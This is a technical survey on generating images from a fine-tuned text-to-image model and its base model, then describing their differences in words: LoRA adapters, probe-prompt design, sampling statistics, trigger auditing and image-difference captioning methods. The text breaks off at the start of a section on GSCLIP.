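# Natural-language explanations of how a fine-tuned image model differs from its base model

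## What is being compared, and why it is put into words

Text-to-image models produce pictures from written descriptions. Anyone can download the better-known open ones, such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX, and train them further on a collection of images, for instance to make every picture look like a Japanese cartoon or to teach the model what one particular dog looks like. The result is a fine-tuned model, and the model it started from is its base model. People share very large numbers of fine-tuned models, often with little explanation of what the further training changed. One family of methods identifies the change by generating images with both models, comparing them, and describing the difference in ordinary language, e.g. "more vivid colours" or "flat, cartoon-like shading".

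### From a prompt to an image

Most open image models use one of two related techniques, denoising diffusion or flow matching (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026, *Monet*). Both start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step.

In diffusion, training begins with a real image x₀. The trainer mixes in random noise ε to produce a degraded copy:

x_s = √a_s · x₀ + √(1 − a_s) · ε

The number a_s is close to 1 at early steps, when the copy looks almost like the original, and close to 0 at late steps, when the copy is almost entirely noise. A neural network receives the degraded copy, the step number and the image's caption, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of this prediction. A text encoder turns each word or word fragment of the caption into a list of numbers, which the network uses as it processes the image.

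Generation runs the process in reverse, starting from pure noise and a prompt instead of an original image. The network predicts the noise, the program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats until a picture is left. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes another common step, called guidance, in which the program makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then amplifies the difference between them by a chosen factor. A higher factor makes the image follow the prompt more closely, so the same weights can give visibly different pictures under different settings.

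Once the settings are fixed, the image depends on the prompt and the noise, so repeating both gives the same image. With fresh noise, "a dog in a park" might give a terrier on one run and a retriever on the next. The model's output distribution for a prompt is the range of images it could produce and how probable each one is. Wang and Gao (2025), in *Deciphering Personalization*, write it as x ~ p(x|t) = G(t, z), where G is the model, t the prompt, z the random noise and x the resulting image. The notation also covers image generators that do not use diffusion.

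### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new images, usually with captions, and does not need many of them. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga series Naruto. Prompts that had produced lifelike images then produced animation-style ones. To teach a model a single object or pet, they used three to five images, following *DreamBooth* (2022), an early method for fine-tuning on one subject.

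Full fine-tuning may alter every weight in the model, and the result is a file as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is much cheaper. It leaves the base model's weights alone and learns a small correction to some of them. If W is one of the base model's weight matrices and v the input to that layer, the layer now computes

W·v + B·A·v

where A and B are two thin matrices, and training changes only these. Take a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which holds a million weights. With a rank of 16 (A has 16 rows, B has 16 columns), the correction needs 16 × (1,000 + 1,000) = 32,000 numbers, about 3% as many. The file that holds these corrections is a LoRA adapter. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation puts its size at around 100 megabytes and notes that it can modify the denoising network, the text encoder or both.

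Adapters made up 94.04% of the 232,164 items that users published on the model-sharing site CivitAI between November 2022 and January 2025, and complete models made up 4.28%, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025).

"The fine-tuned model" can mean more than one model when adapters are used, because whoever loads an adapter also chooses a scale, a factor that multiplies the correction, and can load several adapters together. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) analyses 68,195 processing records from Alibaba's commercial image service. Of these, 22.3% involve at least one adapter, and a single request can carry up to six. A description of what an adapter does at full strength may not hold at half strength or when a second adapter is loaded, so a comparison has to state which adapters were loaded and at what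 scale.

### Two images, two sets, two models

The base model and the fine-tuned model each define a distribution of images x for a prompt t, written p_base(x|t) and p_tuned(x|t). A good description states how the second distribution differs from the first over a range of prompts. Researchers can only inspect a finite number of images from each, and it is easy to assume that what is true of those images is true of the models.

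Suppose both models receive the prompt "a dog in a park", and the base model returns a dog on grass while the fine-tuned model returns a dog in snow. Image difference captioning is the task of describing how images differ, for example "The second picture has snow in it". That statement is true of these two images, but it is very weak evidence about the models, because the base model might also have produced snow from different initial noise.

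If 60 of 100 images from the fine-tuned model contain snow and only 20 of 100 from the base model do, then "snow" describes a difference between the two sets. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, named the task of finding descriptions that are true more often of one set than the other "set difference captioning". A description need not fit every image in the first set, and usually several descriptions qualify. In two sets of photographs of dining tables, the researchers found that "birthday party" was a valid difference but that "people posing for a picture" separated the sets better.

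Averaging over many images also reduces the effect of random noise. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this by generating two batches of images from one unchanged model, using the same 10,000 prompts but different noise. It then measured how strongly each of many visual concepts appeared on average in each batch. On its scale 0.5 means no difference, and the concepts clustered tightly around that value. When it compared base models with adapted versions, in most cases many concepts shifted much further towards 0 or 1 than chance alone could explain.

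A claim about two models also covers images that nobody has generated and prompts that nobody has tried. The snow might appear only because all the prompts mentioned dogs. In *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found that the model PixArt tended to add flames to pictures when the prompt expressed strong emotion, while the model SDXL-Lightning did not. A comparison that used only prompts about furniture would have missed this difference. Those two models were built separately, but fine-tuning can have equally narrow effects. A creator can even produce one on purpose with a trigger, a word or phrase that brings out an otherwise hidden change. A statement about how two models differ is therefore incomplete without the range of prompts used to compare them, because it is a guess outside that range.

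### Embeddings, CLIP and vision-language models

To count how often a phrase is true of thousands of images, a program must match images with text. It usually does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers (vectors) that represent images or texts. Similar items have vectors that are close together. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on captioned images, so that an image and a fitting caption have nearby vectors in the same space.

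The match score is the cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. For an image vector e and a text vector f it is

(e · f) / (‖e‖ ‖f‖)

that is, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the image be (3, 4, 0), the phrase "vivid colours" (4, 3, 0) and the phrase "black and white" (0, 3, 4). Each vector has length 5. The image scores (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96 with "vivid colours" and (0 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.48 with "black and white", so the first phrase fits it better. The size of a single score means little by itself. What matters for comparing models is whether the same phrase scores higher on the fine-tuned model's images than on the base model's.

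CLIP can only score a phrase that someone supplies. A vision-language model (VLM) such as GPT-4o takes images and text as input and outputs text, so it can generate a phrase such as "vivid colours" from a handful of pictures from each model. The phrase may be wrong, or true only of those pictures. Several of the methods therefore use one component to propose phrases from small samples and an embedding model to score them on many more images.

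### Choosing a model and auditing one

A description of how a fine-tuned model differs from its base can help both users and publishers. Users have too many models to try. Wang and Gao count more than 80,000 text-to-image models that individuals have personalised and uploaded to Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site. Users often can't rely on other people's experience either, since Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of all the models it hosts, of every kind, have fewer than 200 downloads. Without descriptions, they have to run the same prompts through one model after another and compare the images by eye. For publishers, a description of what the training actually did helps them correct the data before the next run, which *Match & Choose* (2025) estimates can take several hours and up to 32 gigabytes of storage.

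The other reason is auditing, where someone has to judge a model without knowing its training data. This is common. Nearly 80% of popular open models of all kinds disclosed their training data in 2022, but only 39% did in 2025, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Sharing platforms rely on the descriptions, tags and sample images that uploaders provide, which Qiu and colleagues point out are of little use when the uploader has something to hide. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than a quarter of the 63,288 image adapter files it examined contained detailed training records.

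An honest uploader may not know the full effect of fine-tuning either, so a truthful label such as "Naruto style" can leave out other changes. He et al. took a model that had been edited to reduce gender stereotypes in pictures of professions, then fine-tuned it on the Naruto images, which had nothing to do with the edit. Their gender score for "CEO" had fallen from 0.88 to 0.50 with the edit, and full fine-tuning raised it to 0.70.

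Auditing a model is much harder than choosing one. A person choosing a model mostly wants to know its general character, and can discard a disappointing one after a few pictures. An auditor wants to find what the label omits, which may be rare, unintended or hidden behind a trigger.

### What words add and what they lose

A single number is easier to produce than a description. The standard one is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and the spread of image features in two sets; a low value means that the sets look alike overall. Laria and colleagues show that a low FID can miss damage to particular classes of image. They studied a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 after a method called SPM had removed nudity from it. The FID between its images and the base model's was 3.643, and a related distance, KID, was practically zero. To test whether the model could still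 draw ordinary things, they generated 240 images for each class in a standard set of ten, such as ships or horses, averaged each class's CLIP embeddings, and used the averages to classify real photographs. Accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by as much as 18.9 percentage points. Another removal method, EraseDiff, did produce a high FID, 321.6, but it left the model nearly unusable. Even a high FID does not show which classes got worse.

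Sample images have the opposite weakness, because they show everything but leave the viewer to find the pattern. Wang and Gao describe a model fine-tuned to produce more motion blur. An algorithm could pick out the images most typical of the change, but a viewer might well not notice that they share blur. A phrase such as "more motion blur" names the pattern. Other people can test this claim on new images, and users can search for the phrase across thousands of models.

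Describing the difference in words loses detail. Wang and Gao note that a VLM might summarize a model that had become both more vivid and more abstract as "a modern artistic style", which merges the two changes and doesn't show how strong either is. Some changes are hard to put into words at all. An adapter trained on one person's face makes a very specific difference, but a description like "a woman with short dark hair" would fit millions of people.

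Longer descriptions help only up to a point. Wang and Gao represented the difference between two models as a vector in CLIP's space and tried to rebuild it from the vectors of individual phrases. With 33 phrases, about 19% of it remained unexplained, and with 68, about 10%. Adding more phrases never brought the remainder below roughly 9%. The true remainder is probably larger, because this method measures only the differences that CLIP's embedding captures.

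## Choosing prompts and generating the images

Every method for describing a fine-tuned model's changes starts from generated images, so a mistake in making them ends up in the description. The procedure is to find the base model, collect a list of probe prompts (the prompts that both models will receive), and run both models on each prompt with the same starting noise and settings. Any difference between the two images should then come from the fine-tuning or from chance. The first step can fail because nobody may know what the base model was.

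### Finding the base model

Model pages often don't name the base model. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, looked for the base family of 1,951 community-made image generators and could assign one to only 495. Of those, 41 had a declared base or parent. The researchers inferred the rest from the software the files were made for or from hints in the model's name.

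A wrong base adds differences of its own. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a standard image classifier identified which of four leading open models had made an image with 100% accuracy, on prompts it had not seen in training. People reached only 62.61% on a pairwise version of the task. The models also differed in the styles and backgrounds they added when the prompt specified neither. If e stands for the average embedding of a model's images, then

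e_tuned − e_wrong = (e_tuned − e_true) + (e_true − e_wrong)

and the last bracket, the gap between two unrelated base models, may be larger than the change of interest.

A fine-tuned model may also have several possible base models in a single line of descent. The anime model Animagine-XL-3.1 descends from SDXL, a widely used version of Stable Diffusion, through two earlier Animagine releases. A comparison with SDXL covers all of that training, while a comparison with the previous release covers only the last round.

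The files narrow the search for the base model. An adapter fits only a model whose layers have matching sizes, which is usually enough to identify the architecture. It isn't enough to identify the base, because different bases can share an architecture. Playground v2, for example, has SDXL's architecture, but its makers trained it from scratch. With a complete model, an investigator can compare the weights directly. Earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues recovered a Stable Diffusion family tree this way.

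Someone who has only a model's images must identify its base model from traces in them. Lee, Koo and Kwak (2026), in *CSF*, developed a test that uses a deployed model's outputs to trace it to one of six base families. Chen and colleagues used a network trained to tell real photographs from generated images. They averaged its internal features over each set of images and looked for the known base model with the nearest average. This identified the right base model for 551 of 576 sets from distilled models, weight merges and other close relatives, but for only 1 of 360 sets from models fine-tuned heavily towards a style such as anime or photorealism.

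A controlled experiment in the same study shows how far fine-tuning can move a model. The researchers trained LoRA adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on SDXL, using either 1,200 photographs or 1,221 Naruto illustrations, and generated 400 images at each of three stages. They reduced the features to 64 main directions, scaled these equally, and measured the straight-line distance between averages. On this scale Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL lie 6.76 apart. The adapted models lay at these distances from their own base:

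| Base model | Training images | 250 steps | 1,000 steps | 4,000 steps | Nearest base after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Photographs | 1.99 | 1.92 | 2.15 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Naruto | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.45 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| SDXL | Photographs | 5.81 | 5.48 | 6.82 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
| SDXL | Naruto | 4.82 | 4.99 | 5.27 | SDXL |

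After training on photographs, SDXL was as far from the original SDXL as a different base model is, and slightly nearer to Stable Diffusion 2.1 (a distance of 6.74) than to its true base (6.82). An investigator who assumed that the nearest known model was the base would have picked the wrong one and attributed the differences between two generations of Stable Diffusion to fine-tuning. Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact distances could change on a repeat. But the public style models gave similar results, and a description would be most useful for heavily changed models like these.

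CLIP features are a poor substitute for this search because they reflect a model's style more than its origin. In CLIP's space, Animagine-XL-3.1 is closer to an anime model built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (a distance of 2.00) than to its own base, SDXL (2.92). If more than one base remains plausible, it is safest to repeat the comparison with each and give most weight to the differences that appear every time.

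### Choosing the probe prompts

A description of how the models differ holds only for the kinds of prompts used to produce it, so the prompts should resemble those that people will use. Captions of photographs, such as those in the COCO dataset, cover everyday scenes well but rarely describe fantasy art. DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users, is closer to real use.

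Most prompts should leave style open. If the prompt is "a cartoon of a dog", both models will probably draw a cartoon, so the images won't show whether fine-tuning made cartoons more likely. "A dog in a park" can reveal that change. The scenes should also vary, because the mix of categories a model generates changes substantially with the context of the scene, as *CSF* reports.

General prompts can miss what the model was fine-tuned to do. An adapter for one person's face may barely change images of landscapes, so the list also needs some prompts on the model's stated subject, including any trigger word its publisher gives. These prompts belong in a separate group, because mixing them with the rest would make a change that appears only on these prompts look like a general one.

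It also helps to hold some prompts back for testing. When comparing two Stable Diffusion versions, Dunlap and colleagues generated 1,634 images from one prompt collection to find candidate differences and 10,000 from another to check them.

### Why both models get the same prompts and seeds

Suppose a program scores every image for brightness. A beach will usually be brighter than a cave, whichever model drew it. For prompt i, the scores can be written as

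base model: c_i + u_i
fine-tuned model: c_i + d + v_i

where c_i is the part that comes from the prompt, d is the effect of fine-tuning, and u_i and v_i are the parts that come from random noise. Subtracting the first score from the second removes c_i and leaves d + v_i − u_i. If the two models receive different prompts, the beaches and caves no longer cancel.

Say the prompt part has a standard deviation of 3 and each noise part has one of 1. With 100 images per model, the standard error of the estimated effect is

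different prompts: √(2 × (9 + 1) / 100) ≈ 0.45
same prompts: √(2 × 1 / 100) ≈ 0.14

A true effect of 0.4 would be indistinguishable from noise in the first case but clear in the second. Reaching the same precision with different prompts would take 1,000 images per model. Wang and Gao apply this paired comparison to embeddings by subtracting the base image's vector from the fine-tuned image's vector for each prompt, then averaging the differences.

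Generating more images doesn't help when the two models' prompts differ systematically. The sample images on a model's page come from prompts the uploader chose, perhaps mostly for dramatic portraits at sunset. Comparing them with base-model images generated from other prompts would make the uploader's choice of subject look like an effect of fine-tuning.

Using the same seed for both models can also reduce the noise part. A seed is the number from which the program generates the starting noise, and two related models that start from the same noise often produce similar layouts. This helps less the more the models differ, and the benefit is mostly lost if they generate images of different sizes, because the noise then has a different shape.

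For a fixed number of images, it is usually better to use many prompts with one seed each than a few prompts with many seeds. The effect of fine-tuning varies from prompt to prompt, and only more prompts average that variation out. If the effect's variance across prompts is τ², it contributes τ²/400 to the variance of the estimate with 400 prompts, but τ²/40 with 40 prompts run ten times each. Chen and colleagues used 400 captions with one seed per caption, shared by all models. But a question about a single prompt, such as how often "CEO" produces a man, requires many seeds for that prompt.

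### Settings that look like a change

To measure how much settings alone can change the images, Chen and colleagues ran SDXL twice with the same weights, prompts and seeds, first with 30 sampling steps and a guidance factor of 7.0, then with 50 steps and a factor of 5.0. The distance between the two sets of images was 2.61, compared with 6.76 between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on the same scale. This shift was larger than the one produced by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Naruto for 4,000 steps.

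In CLIP's space, the same change of settings moved the images by only 0.31, about a tenth of the distance between SDXL and Animagine-XL-3.1. A method that scores phrases with CLIP should therefore be much less sensitive to these settings than a forensic detector. This evidence is limited, because the researchers tried only one alternative and changed both settings at once. Higher guidance often strengthens colour and contrast, which a VLM could easily describe as "more vivid colours".

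Image size matters too. When the researchers generated SDXL images at 512 pixels instead of 1,024, their method no longer matched any of the sets to SDXL.

Another possible cause is the decoder, which turns the model's compressed internal image into pixels. Openjourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, comes with a different decoder, and its images could not be traced back to its base. After the researchers substituted the original decoder, all 24 sets of images could be. Anyone comparing such a model with its base can therefore generate images with the model's own decoder, to describe what users will see, and again with the base model's decoder, to isolate the effect of the other weights.

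Saving the two models' images differently can also create a false difference. Chen and colleagues' method wrongly flagged 35% of image sets from known generators as new when its reference images were unprocessed, and 2% when they had gone through the same compression and editing as the test images. Both models' images should therefore be resized the same way and saved in the same file format.

The two models can't always be run with the same settings. SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL trained to generate images quickly, needs only 4 steps and no guidance, whereas SDXL normally runs with about 30 steps and strong guidance. Running either model with the other's settings would mostly show how poorly it works with them. The fairest option is to run each with its publisher's recommended settings and state that the description covers the weights and settings together.

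### How many prompts are enough

Wang and Gao measured how quickly the average difference between two models stabilizes as the number of prompts grows. They computed it from a very large number of prompts, then from smaller samples, and recorded the cosine distance between the results (1 minus the cosine similarity, so 0 means the same direction). They did this for models fine-tuned on a style-transfer dataset of ordinary pictures re-rendered in 50 styles, and on paintings from WikiArt.

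| Error with | 10 prompts | 25 prompts | 100 prompts | 200 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style transfer | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| WikiArt | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

With 25 prompts, the WikiArt estimate points about 31 degrees away from the large-sample direction, and with 200, about 11 degrees. For both WikiArt and style transfer, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, as expected from random variation, but WikiArt needs about five times as many prompts for the same accuracy. The researchers conclude that 25 to 50 prompts are enough for style transfer, where most of the difference is in texture, and 100 to 200 for WikiArt.

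Merely detecting that two sets come from different models takes fewer images. When Chen and colleagues compared sets from unfamiliar and known generators, the unfamiliar set received the higher novelty score 63% of the time with one image per set, 89% with eight and 92% with sixteen.

All these figures concern changes that affect most images. A striking change that appears for one prompt in a hundred adds only a hundredth of its size to the average, so an analyst can miss it even when the average is very stable. Matched pairs partly solve this, because the analyst can sort the prompts by how much their two images differ and inspect the pairs that differ most.

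### Rare changes and triggers

Finding no sign of a change in a sample does put a limit on how common it can be. Suppose a fraction p of prompts drawn at random would reveal it. The chance that none of n prompts does is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with an empty result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 random prompts reveal no difference between the two models, we can be 95% confident that the change affects at most about 1% of such prompts. With 3,000 prompts, the limit is 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A change that affects one prompt in a thousand has only a 26% chance of appearing in a sample of 300.

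The rule assumes that whoever checks the images would recognise the change every time. If the check catches only half the cases, the limit doubles, to about 2% for 300 prompts. A test with one seed per prompt can set an upper limit on the share of images affected, not the share of prompts. If a change appears with only some seeds, and shows up in half the images for 2% of prompts, it affects 1% of images.

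The rule also applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample. Suppose a creator trains a model to insert a company's logo whenever the prompt contains the invented word "velqor". No ordinary photo caption contains that word. An auditor could run 300 captions, or three million, and correctly conclude that the logo is very rare for such captions, but it would still appear every time someone typed the trigger word. Guessing the word at random is impractical because there are 26⁶, or about 309 million, six-letter strings. Finding a trigger requires search methods designed for the purpose.

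## Describing the difference between two single images

Once both models have run on the same prompts, the simplest way to compare them is to take one image from each and describe how the two differ. This task is called image difference captioning, and researchers have worked on it since 2018. Most early systems compare two photographs of the same place taken at different times, because they were built for other uses, such as surveillance.

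### The first system

Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Learning to Describe Differences Between Pairs of Similar Images*, introduced the task with 13,192 pairs of frames from surveillance cameras. They kept pairs whose pixels differed by a moderate amount, so that only a small part of the scene had changed, and paid people to describe every difference. A typical description was "The blue truck is no longer there."

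Their program marks the pixels whose colour differs between the two frames and groups neighbouring ones into clusters. Each cluster roughly matches an object that has moved, appeared or left. Many clusters are too trivial to mention, so the program also learns which ones people tend to describe. If k stands for a cluster, then

P(sentence | images) = Σ_k P(k | images) · P(sentence | k, images)

The first factor is the probability that a person would mention cluster k, which the program estimates from the cluster's size and shape. The second is the probability that a person would use the sentence to describe that part of the picture. Training adjusts both to make the human-written sentences more probable.

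The standard score in this field is CIDEr, which counts the word sequences that a caption shares with human captions and gives rarer ones more weight. On the scale that later papers use, this program scored 32.8, and a similar captioner without the clusters scored 26.3. The program made basic mistakes, describing a truck as gone when it had only moved, confusing appearing with disappearing, and getting colours wrong.

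The approach depends on a fixed camera. Images from two different generators usually differ in nearly every pixel, even when they start from the same noise, so the clusters would merge into one that covers the whole picture. A captioner for such pairs has to compare what the images contain.

### Diff Caption

Diff Caption describes the difference between two single images. *Image Difference Captioning with Pre-training and Contrastive Learning* (Yao, Wang and Jin, 2022) introduced the model. Wang and Gao, who tested it on fine-tuned image generators, gave it the name Diff Caption.

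Diff Caption starts with ResNet-101, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. ResNet-101 divides each image into a 7 × 7 grid and outputs 2,048 numbers for each cell. Diff Caption then reduces these to 512 numbers per cell, the same length as its word vectors, and adds a code for the cell's position and the image it belongs to.

A single-image encoder then processes each image separately. It is a transformer, a network that updates each vector using information from the others, so the vector for a bird's beak can include information about the wing. Next, a pair encoder does the same across both images, which lets the model compare the two beaks even if the birds are in different parts of the images. Finally, a cross-modal transformer combines the image vectors with the words of the caption.

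Human captions for image pairs are expensive, and Birds-to-Words, one of the two datasets used, has only 4,860 pairs. The researchers therefore trained the model on three preliminary tasks before training it to write captions.

In the first task, the program hides 15% of the words in a caption, and the model predicts them from the remaining words and both images. If a hidden word is the colour of the second bird, the model has to get it from the images.

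In the second task, the program replaces 15% of the cell vectors in one image with zeros, and the model reconstructs them from the caption, the other cells and the other image. Each reconstruction only has to be more similar to the original vector than to the vectors of other cells.

In the third task the model learns to tell the true caption from six false ones, two of each of these kinds:

- *Retrieve* takes a very similar caption from another pair of images.
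- *Replace* swaps the most distinctive nouns and adjectives for random ones. In one example, "tuft" became "spotting" and "orange" became "greenish".
- *Confuse* exchanges the subjects. "Animal1 has a longer tail than animal2" becomes "animal2 has a longer tail than animal1".

The *confuse* captions matter most for comparing two models, because a description that reverses the direction of a change is worse than none.

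The model learns to separate true from false captions by reducing a contrastive loss:

L = −log [ exp(d(V, T⁺)/τ) / ( exp(d(V, T⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(d(V, T⁻)/τ) ) ]

The vector V represents the image pair, T⁺ is the true caption, and each T⁻ is a false one. The function d is the cosine similarity, and the constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction is the true caption's share of the total score. The loss falls when the true caption moves closer to the images or the false ones move away.

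Suppose all seven captions are equally similar to the images at first. The true caption then gets a share of 1/7, and the loss is −log(1/7) ≈ 1.95. If training raises its similarity to 0.8 and lowers that of the false captions to −0.4, its share becomes 2.23 / (2.23 + 6 × 0.67) ≈ 0.36, and the loss falls to about 1.03. The task with hidden image cells uses the same formula, except that the reconstructed vector replaces V, the original vector replaces T⁺, and the vectors of other cells replace those of the false captions.

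After these tasks the model practises writing whole captions, predicting each word from the images and the words before it.

### How well Diff Caption works

The other dataset, CLEVR-Change, consists of computer-rendered scenes of simple objects such as cubes and balls. In half of the pairs an object changes. In the other half only the viewpoint, zoom or lighting does, and the correct caption states that nothing has changed. Diff Caption reached a CIDEr score of 128.9, against 118.7 for the best earlier system. When Yao and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that most of the gain came from the hidden image cells:

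| Version | CIDEr on CLEVR-Change |
|---|---|
| No preliminary tasks | 89.8 |
| Missing words only | 94.9 |
| Missing words and hidden image cells | 119.7 |
| All three tasks | 128.9 |
| All three tasks, without the single-image and pair encoders | 107.9 |

Progress on this dataset has been slow since then. In a comparison in *Leveraging Textual Compositional Reasoning for Robust Change Captioning* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025), the highest score is 131.3.

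Each pair in Birds-to-Words shows two different birds in the wild. The main measure is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that a caption shares, in the same order, with a human one. Diff Caption scored 48.4, or 49.1 with extra bird data, compared with 45.6 for the best earlier system. But that earlier system scored slightly higher on BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words, so the improvement on real photographs is less clear. Diff Caption's captions also tended to repeat or contradict themselves.

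All these scores measure shared wording, which is a weak test of whether a caption is true. In an example from *EditInspector* (Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025), an edit replaced a tree with a flowerbed. A caption that reversed the change, saying a tree had replaced the flowerbed, still scored 0.79 out of 1 on ROUGE-L because it used nearly the same words.

A more serious problem for comparing image generators is that captioners trained on CLEVR-Change learn to ignore changes in lighting and viewpoint. Diff Caption's biggest lead over earlier systems was on pairs with those changes. Fine-tuning often changes lighting, colour and composition, so a captioner trained this way would tend to report that nothing had changed. Someone could retrain it on pairs of generated images, but people would first need to write thousands of captions.

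*Changes to Captions* (Chang and Ghamisi, 2023) introduces Chg2Cap, which has the same limitation. It describes what has changed on the ground between two satellite images of the same place, such as new houses or roads, and is meant to do so regardless of season or light. It too extracts features with ResNet-101, then applies attention within each image and across the two, adds a measure of their similarity at each point, and generates a caption with a transformer. Its larger training set covers 20 regions of Texas and has a vocabulary of 497 words.

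Diff Caption and Chg2Cap did worst in Wang and Gao's main tests on fine-tuned models. Wang and Gao attribute this to both methods' use of a single pair of images. The mismatch between bird or satellite images and art styles is probably another cause.

### Asking a vision-language model

A VLM can describe the difference between two images without special training. The user supplies one image from the base model and one from the fine-tuned model and asks what differs. The user can also ask for a list of separate aspects. The answer can use any vocabulary, including style words such as "grainy" or "pastel".

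VLMs released up to about 2024 were poor at describing the difference between two images. Yosef and colleagues tested several on 783 photographs and their edited versions. GPT-4o did best but named the main change in only 39% of cases. It found 12% of all the differences that people had listed, and 60% of the differences it reported matched none of theirs. Gemini 1.5 reported no difference in 24% of pairs, although every photograph had been edited. The researchers raised accuracy on the main change to 75% by having a VLM caption the edited area at three levels of zoom. That method requires knowing where the edit is and what it was meant to do, which nobody knows for a fine-tuned model.

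Tests on the surveillance pairs gave similar results. Park and colleagues found that a VLM given both images scored only 12.3 on CIDEr, while a specially trained captioner that used the VLM's separate descriptions of each image scored 49.5. *Different Changes Require Different Reasoning* (2026) reports scores of 17.5 to 21.6 for other VLMs not trained on the task and 51.4 for one that was. Some of this gap comes from wording, because a trained captioner learns the short phrases that the human annotators used, and CIDEr rewards them.

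Current VLMs are much better. Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026) note in *VDiff-Bench* that Gemini 3.5 easily describes the changes in rendered scenes like those of CLEVR-Change, including shifts of camera angle that the reference captions leave out. On the benchmark's own multiple-choice questions, which are harder, eleven VLMs scored between 35.8% and 89.6%. The choice of VLM therefore matters a great deal, and even the best make mistakes on single pairs.

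A VLM may also judge images differently from people. Yoo (2024), in *Fine Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Correcting Anomalous Images*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 because it often produced distorted bodies when the prompt described a person lying on grass or in the street. For each of ten prompts, ten people compared an image from the original model with one from the fine-tuned model and chose the more natural one. They picked the fine-tuned model's image in 94 of 100 comparisons. ChatGPT picked the original model's image for all ten prompts, and Claude 3.5 did so for nine.

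This test measured preference, and a VLM could prefer the wrong image yet still describe the difference correctly. But a VLM that rates a distorted body as more natural may well omit the distortion from its description, and here the distortion was the main thing that fine-tuning had changed. The order of the images may also explain the result. The survey results always list the fine-tuned image on the left, and Yoo reports no test with the sides swapped. If the VLMs received the images in that order, a bias towards the right-hand image would produce almost the same result. When using a VLM to compare images, running each pair in both orders and discarding differences that appear in only one would help guard against this bias.

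### Why one pair cannot represent a model

Even a perfect description of how two images differ may be a poor description of how the two models differ. Suppose fine-tuning has had one general effect, making the model more likely to produce warm evening light. Both models receive five prompts.

| Prompt | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| A dog in a park | Terrier, no people, midday light | Retriever, a jogger, evening light |
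| A bowl of fruit | Apples, wooden table, midday light | Grapes, white tablecloth, evening light |
| A street in the rain | Two pedestrians, grey light | Red car, no people, grey light |
| A woman reading | Armchair, midday light | Sofa, a cat, evening light |
| A mountain lake | Rowing boat, midday light | No boat, evening light |

Someone who saw only the dogs could correctly report differences in the breed, the light and the presence of a jogger, but couldn't tell from that pair that only the light is typical of the fine-tuned model. Someone who saw only the rainy street would report that a car had replaced the pedestrians and would miss the model's tendency toward evening light. Evening light appears in four of the five pairs. Bystanders appear in one pair and disappear in another, and no other difference occurs more than once.

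Chance differences between two images can far outnumber those that reflect a difference between the models. Suppose 80% of the fine-tuned model's images have evening light and 10% of the base model's do. If the two images vary independently, the chance that a pair shows this difference is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Now suppose a detail is equally common in both models, such as a person in the background of 30% of images. The chance that it appears in only one of the two images is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. With twenty such details, an average pair has more than eight chance differences and at most one that reflects a difference between the models.

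Five pairs help but aren't enough. Suppose an analyst accepts any difference that occurs in the same direction in at least three of the five. The evening light passes this test 86% of the time. Each chance difference passes only 6.6% of the time, but twenty details that can each differ in two directions make forty possible chance differences, so two or three will usually pass too. With 50 pairs and a threshold of 25, the evening light almost always passes and chance differences almost never do. Complex changes can require even more pairs, as Wang and Gao found with the WikiArt models.

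Using the same seed for both images makes them more alike, but a difference between them may still not reflect a general tendency of the fine-tuned model. If the prompt, seed and settings are identical, fine-tuning caused every difference in the pair. But the same change of weights might turn a terrier into a retriever with one seed and a retriever into a terrier with another, leaving the overall mix of breeds unchanged.

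A single pair of images is enough to show that a model can produce something. If one image contains a company's logo that the prompt did not ask for, the model that made it can produce that logo unprompted. Finding out how often it does so and whether the base model does it too requires many images. For those questions, a description of one pair is useful mainly as a source of phrases to test on larger sets.

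## Testing a list of phrases against two image sets: GSCLIP

A method that proposes phrases and then scores them on large sets can work even if many of the proposals are bad, as long as some are good, because the scoring filters out the bad ones. Researchers developed this approach for text before applying it to images.

### Proposing and checking descriptions of text

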